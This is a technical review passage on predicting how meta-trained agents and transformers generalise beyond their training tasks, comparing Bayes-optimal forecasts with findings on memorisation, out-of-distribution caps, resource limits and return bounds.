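The theory suggests that we can forecast a trained agent's behaviour on new tasks by computing the Bayes-optimal agent for its training prior, horizon and discount, and running that agent on the same tasks.

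The training distribution can give specific predictions of how an agent will generalise, but they are sometimes wrong. They mostly held for Petrov and colleagues' transformer on bandits with extreme win probabilities, but failed for the agents that Wang and colleagues trained on hard linked bandits. Those agents should have followed majority rule on the easier versions, but they did relatively poorly.

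For most tasks, nobody can compute the exact Bayes-optimal agent. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) notes that classical planners scale poorly and need to know the form of the task's dynamics and rewards in advance. Newer methods learn a task model with neural networks, but they can only approximate the posterior, and the approximation may fail to distinguish between tasks. The paper's method instead learns features and assumes that each task's dynamics and rewards depend on them linearly, which gives the posterior an exact formula. But the posterior is exact only for the learned model, and the policy that uses it is still trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

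The forecast also needs a fixed, known distribution. Suppose the first half of training uses coins with biases from Beta(1,5) and the second half uses coins with uniformly distributed biases. A predictor that is optimal for all these coins together gives a new coin a 0.33 chance of heads, whatever order the coins came in. A network will probably start closer to 0.5, because it trained most recently on the uniform coins.

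Even with a fixed distribution, the forecast can be wrong because of limited capacity, incomplete training or rare histories. For example, it would have been far too high for the RL² agents that never learned to explore on Norman and Clune's bandit.

### Training on a finite set of tasks

The training prior can be a poor guide to how an agent will generalise when training reuses a limited set of tasks. An agent that is exactly optimal for 100 sampled tasks treats every new task as one of those 100.

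How much this matters depends on whether the evidence can rule out all the training tasks. Suppose each task has 1,000 doors with a reward behind one of them, and in training the reward is always behind one of the same 100. The optimal agent tries those 100 first. If it finds nothing, it has a history that no training task could produce, so what it does next cannot affect its reward in training. It can then open the other 900 doors, which lets it solve all 1,000 tasks while still being optimal for the 100.

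When results are noisy, a predictor that generalises loses some accuracy on the training tasks. Suppose a predictor must estimate a line's slope from noisy points. Every training line has a slope of 0 or 2, but the new line has a slope of 1.2. The table shows the estimated slope if each example happens to lie exactly on the new line at x = 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. Ridge regression, in the last column, is optimal when slopes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

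| Examples | Exact predictor for slopes 0 and 2 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.19 |

More evidence makes the exact predictor more confident in the wrong slope. Noise could always explain the mismatch, so the posterior stays defined and gives probability only to the two training tasks. Ridge regression approaches the true slope, but it does worse than the exact predictor on the training lines. A network that uses ridge regression is therefore not Bayes-optimal for its training prior, but it does better on most new lines.

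In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these rules a transformer learns. Each task had eight hidden weights, and the transformer had to predict a noisy weighted sum from up to 16 examples. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution and trained the transformer only on those.

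With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the exact predictor for those tasks, which has low error on the training tasks and high error on new ones. With more tasks, the network moved towards ridge regression. It then did much better than the exact predictor on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had seen each task too few times by training with two and four times as many examples of every task. At 32,768 tasks, the standard run already included about 3,900 sequences per task. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data moved the network towards the exact predictor for the training tasks. Above the threshold, it moved the network further towards ridge regression, even though this kept the training loss higher than necessary.

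Imprecise memory doesn't fully explain the result either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the prior with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud's size to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the exact predictor for this blurred prior.

They call the network's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian. It departs from Bayes-optimality for the training prior but nearly matches the Bayes-optimal predictor for the wider distribution from which they sampled the tasks.

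### Training time and network size

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this pattern into a forecast that takes training into account. They trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns, solve regression problems and classify items. In their model, a network's prediction is a weighted average of two exact predictors. The memorising predictor uses the set of training tasks as its prior, while the generalising predictor uses the distribution those tasks came from. The log odds of the memorising predictor are

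c · N^(1−a) · L(D) − K(D)

Here N is the number of training steps and D the number of training tasks. L(D) is how much memorising the training tasks lowers the average loss on them, and K(D) is the extra complexity of memorising them. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity from the size of its code and data after compression with standard programs. The model has only three free constants: a, c, and one inside K that sets how heavily complexity counts.

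Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network uses the simpler, general rule. The other term grows with training, so the network may later switch to memorising and do worse on new tasks. More training tasks delay the switch, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorise more, which corresponds to a smaller complexity penalty in the model. Raventós and colleagues similarly found that small networks needed more training tasks before they generalised if they had more layers or wider embeddings.

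Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then predicted the networks' outputs for other combinations. The predictions were very accurate, with an average R² of 0.97 on regression, where 1 would be perfect. But they required the length of training and the complexity penalty as well as the training distribution.

The two groups disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression, even when they trained a small network for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Their evidence comes mainly from the urn task, so the disagreement may partly reflect the difference between tasks. By their formula, the switch to memorising could also take longer than any practical training run.

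Their model also covers only sequences from the training tasks, so it can't yet predict how an agent will behave on new tasks. They describe extending it to new tasks as an important next step.

### When training leaves out part of the range

In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same wide distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left part of the range out of training. Each task was a linear function whose weights were the coordinates of a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained each transformer on tasks from a cap around one pole of the sphere, using a different cap size for each transformer.

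Networks trained on a cap of less than about 120° (measured from the pole to the edge) did well only inside it. With a larger cap, they did about equally well everywhere on the sphere. But within their caps, networks trained on small caps beat ordinary least squares when they had few examples, because they could rely on a narrow prior.

Goddard and colleagues argue that the exact predictor for a cap can at best choose the point in the cap closest to the new task. It can do somewhat better by averaging several points, because the average lies inside the sphere, but not nearly well enough to match the transformers. Every point in a 120° cap, and so every average of such points, has a coordinate of at least −0.5 along the axis through the pole. A task 175° from the pole has a coordinate of −0.996, so the squared error in the weights is at least about 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting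 zero. The transformers had low error even there, so no posterior over their training tasks could have produced their predictions.

Without noise, the examples soon contradict every task in the cap. The exact posterior is then undefined, so the network's success doesn't count as a departure from Bayes-optimality. Goddard and colleagues also ran a version with noise, where the posterior always exists. The networks still generalised to the whole sphere once the cap reached about 135°, and here they did depart from Bayes-optimality for their training prior. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce the networks' predictions.

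Later work also suggests that diverse training tasks help learners generalise. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified model that diverse training tasks can lead to success on tasks with zero probability in training, and finds that the result extends to transformers such as GPT-2. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) suggests that generalising can reduce accuracy on the training tasks, depending on the learner. It compares a kernel learner with a feature learner as the number of training tasks increases and the total amount of data stays fixed. The gap in performance between training tasks and new ones narrowed for both, but the kernel learner became less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

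### How many tasks does an agent need?

All these networks make predictions, so they never have to explore. For agents, Rimon and colleagues ask how many sampled tasks are enough to act almost optimally on the whole distribution. Their method estimates the task distribution by smoothing the sample, then uses the Bayes-optimal agent for the estimate. If n is the number of sampled tasks and d the number of parameters that distinguish one task from another, the bound on the lost return shrinks in proportion to

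(log n / n)^(1/(2+d))

for distributions without sharp jumps. To bring this factor down to 0.1 takes about 9,000 tasks with one parameter, 117,000 with two, and 260 billion with eight. The bound also contains constants, which can make the required numbers larger still. Rimon and colleagues show that the relevant d can be much smaller than the number of parameters if the tasks vary in only a few important ways.

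In practice, an agent can need far fewer tasks. In tests on the semicircle task, VariBAD, which has a recurrent memory, failed on new goals after training on 10, with or without smoothing. Smoothing helped with 20 or 30 training goals, and with 40 the agent was already close to optimal without it. That agent could still have been optimal for its 40 training goals. They lie only 4.5° apart on average, so an agent that checked just those points would come close to most new goals.

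Knowing that there are only a few possible tasks doesn't always help. *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* (2025) studies agents that plan their exploration in advance for a known set of bandits. For some sets, this knowledge makes the problem no easier than facing an unknown bandit. The paper therefore concentrates on bandits that differ by at least a minimum amount, and notes that an agent can treat very similar bandits as a single task with limited loss.

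### Estimating the effective prior from behaviour

The forecast can also run in reverse. The experimenter looks for the prior that best explains the agent's behaviour, then uses it to predict what the agent will do in other situations:

1. Choose a family of candidate priors, such as all Beta distributions, and fix the horizon and discount.
2. Give the agent a set of constructed histories and record its responses.
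3. Find the candidate that makes these responses most likely, allowing for some random error.
4. Compare the candidate's predictions with the agent's responses to held-out histories.

The held-out histories should differ in kind from those used to fit the prior, for example by being longer or more lopsided. Otherwise, the test shows only that the prior describes familiar situations.

A few of a predictor's responses can be enough to show that no Beta prior describes it. Suppose a network gives a coin a 0.40 chance of heads before any toss and 0.50 after one head. The only Beta prior that fits both responses is Beta(2,3), which gives a 0.67 chance of heads after eight heads in ten tosses. If the network instead gives 0.80 after those ten tosses, no Beta prior fits all three responses.

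Choices reveal less, because each one only shows which action the agent preferred. Suppose a task lasts four pulls. A safe arm gives 0.6 on every pull, and an unknown arm gives 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. If that probability is uniformly distributed, the Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm first, which raises its expected total from 2.40 to 2.43. An agent that starts with the safe arm could have a different prior, discount future rewards, or be unable to remember results:

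| Agent | First pull | After one win on the unknown arm | After two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, no discounting | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Beta(2,2) prior, no discounting | safe | unknown | unknown |
| Uniform prior, discount factor 0.8 | safe | unknown | unknown |
| Uniform prior, forgets every result | safe | safe | safe |

The forgetful agent is easy to identify from its choices after a win. But with suitable tie-breaking, the agent with the Beta(2,2) prior and the agent that discounts make the same choice after every possible history in this task. No amount of data from the task can then show whether an agent believes that extreme arms are rare or puts less weight on future rewards.

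The experimenter has to change the task to separate these explanations. With only one pull left, discounting makes no difference. After one win, the unknown arm's estimated win probability is 0.67 under the uniform prior and 0.60 under Beta(2,2), so a safe arm that gives 0.63 would distinguish the two priors. However, if every safe arm in training gave 0.6, the agent's response to the new one might reflect how its network generalises more than its prior.

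Sometimes no single prior correctly describes an agent's behaviour. The model of Wurgaft and colleagues combines two predictors, with weights that depend on training and stay fixed throughout a sequence. A Bayesian agent unsure which of two priors was correct would instead update the weights as evidence came in.

Suppose the memorising predictor's prior covers only coin biases of 0.2 and 0.5, the generalising predictor's prior is uniform, and both predictors start with equal weight. After 18 heads in 20 tosses, they predict heads with probability 0.50 and 0.86 respectively. Their weighted average is 0.68 if the weights stay fixed, but 0.86 if the weights are updated, because nearly all the weight then goes to the generalising predictor. An experimenter can therefore distinguish fixed from updated weights, but only with a sequence on which the two predictions clearly differ.

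### Agents with limited resources

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of limited resources directly by restricting how much information a recurrent RL² agent's weights can hold. Training produces a probability distribution q over the weights W instead of a single set of values. It maximises expected return under the condition

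KL( q(W) ‖ p(W) ) ≤ C

where p is a reference distribution. The left side, called the description length, is the amount of information needed to specify the trained weights. A weight that the agent can leave vague adds little to it. Binz and Schulz trained agents with limits from 1 to 10,000 nats on two-armed bandits with ten pulls.

The agents' strategies changed gradually with the limit. Up to about 100 nats, their choices were noisy and depended mainly on which arm had the higher estimated mean. Above that, their behaviour increasingly resembled Thompson sampling. From about 1,000 nats, they also showed a slight preference for the more uncertain arm. Binz and Schulz compared strategies, not the reward lost relative to the Bayes-optimal agent, so these results don't show how quickly the agents approach the optimum.

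They then compared the agents with 44 people who had played the same kind of bandit. The restricted agents described the choices of 32 people better than any standard exploration strategy did. The comparison used a score that penalises extra parameters, which is a weaker test than predicting choices on new kinds of history.

A limit can also produce errors that look like a preference for risk. In the Iowa Gambling Task, two arms give 100 on every pull but occasionally carry large penalties, so they lose 25 per pull on average. The other two give 50 with smaller penalties and gain 25 on average. Agents with a high limit mostly chose the profitable arms, but those with a sufficiently low limit chose the losing ones, as did patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in decisions. Binz and Schulz explain that the constant reward is easier to estimate than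 the irregular penalty, so an agent with few resources learns mainly about the reward.

Binz and Schulz also tested whether a different prior could explain behaviour that the limit on description length didn't. Between adolescence and adulthood, people increasingly choose the less familiar arm when they have more pulls left to use what they learn. Agents showed the same change as their description length grew, but the effect was only about half as large. If people expect noisier rewards than the task contains, their additional exploration could be correct inference from a different prior. Binz and Schulz therefore retrained the agents on rewards whose noise had a 50% larger standard deviation. The effect grew but remained smaller than in people, so the limit and this change of prior together didn't fully explain the behaviour.

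A resource limit can also help on unfamiliar tasks. Binz and Schulz suggest that short descriptions could favour strategies that work across many kinds of task. Regression results from Raventós and colleagues are consistent with this. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, let transformers generalise after fewer training tasks but also made them less accurate.

The best policy available within a limited agent's limit would therefore be a better forecast of its behaviour. But this requires knowing the limit, and Binz and Schulz found those policies by training networks, so the forecast for one trained network would come from another trained network.

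### A bound on the loss in new tasks

If the exact behaviour is out of reach, a guarantee on reward might still be useful. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves an upper bound on how much an agent's average return falls between its training tasks and a different test distribution. For n independently drawn training tasks and rewards between 0 and 1,

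training return − test return ≤ √( 2·(I/n + D) ) / (1 − γ)

I is the mutual information between everything the agent learned and its sample of training tasks. It is large if a different sample would have produced very different parameters. D is the KL divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution, and γ is the discount factor. Evaluating the bound requires both task distributions and I, which can't be determined from a single trained network.

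Even without I, the bound is usually too large to be useful. No agent can earn more than 1/(1−γ), so the bound is uninformative once D exceeds 0.5 nats. If training goals cover a quarter of a circle and test goals cover all of it, D is ln 4, or 1.39, and the bound is at least 1.66 times the highest possible return. If the test goals lie in a different quarter, D is infinite.

D is also infinite if the test uses only some of the training tasks, because the test distribution then gives the other training tasks zero probability. Liu derives a separate bound for this case, based on how much the agent's results on the target tasks depend on which sample of data it received. This bound suggests that adding training tasks unrelated to the target tasks may not help.

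Unlike the total variation bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, Liu's approach can split D into contributions from changes in starting states, dynamics and rewards. This shows which change contributes most, but small changes add up over an episode. For example, if an arm's win rate changes from 0.7 to 0.8, each step adds 0.028 nats to the upper limit on D, so the limit passes 0.5 after 18 steps.

The bound could in principle be informative when the change is small and I is measured well. It gives no usable number for the changes in the earlier experiments, such as goals in another quarter of a circle. It also limits only how far return can fall, so it can't predict which actions an agent will take.

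### When nobody can write down the training distribution

The forecasting procedure fails at its first step for large language models. Raventós and colleagues chose regression partly because, they say, the question is hard to analyse for general language modelling, where the training data is large and complex and the tasks a model should be able to learn are only vaguely defined. It is also unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are.

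Some training sets do consist of clearly defined tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, including Mastermind and Maze. The paper argues that the games differ too much for a fixed strategy to transfer, so the model has to work out each new game from its own attempts. A prior over the training games assigns zero probability to the test games, so it is little help in predicting how the model will play them.

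The transformer experiments support more limited expectations. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted networks' outputs without access to their weights, but they did so in settings where two known predictors explained most of the behaviour. They also found that larger networks memorised more, and they suggest that larger models may generally penalise complexity less.

Raventós and colleagues suggest that language models may solve many tasks that differ greatly from their training text, because training on a moderate number of regression tasks was enough for transformers to solve new ones. They also warn that more data alone may not help, since with fewer tasks than this threshold, more data made results on new tasks worse. They say researchers need to find out what counts as a task in language modelling before applying these findings to language.
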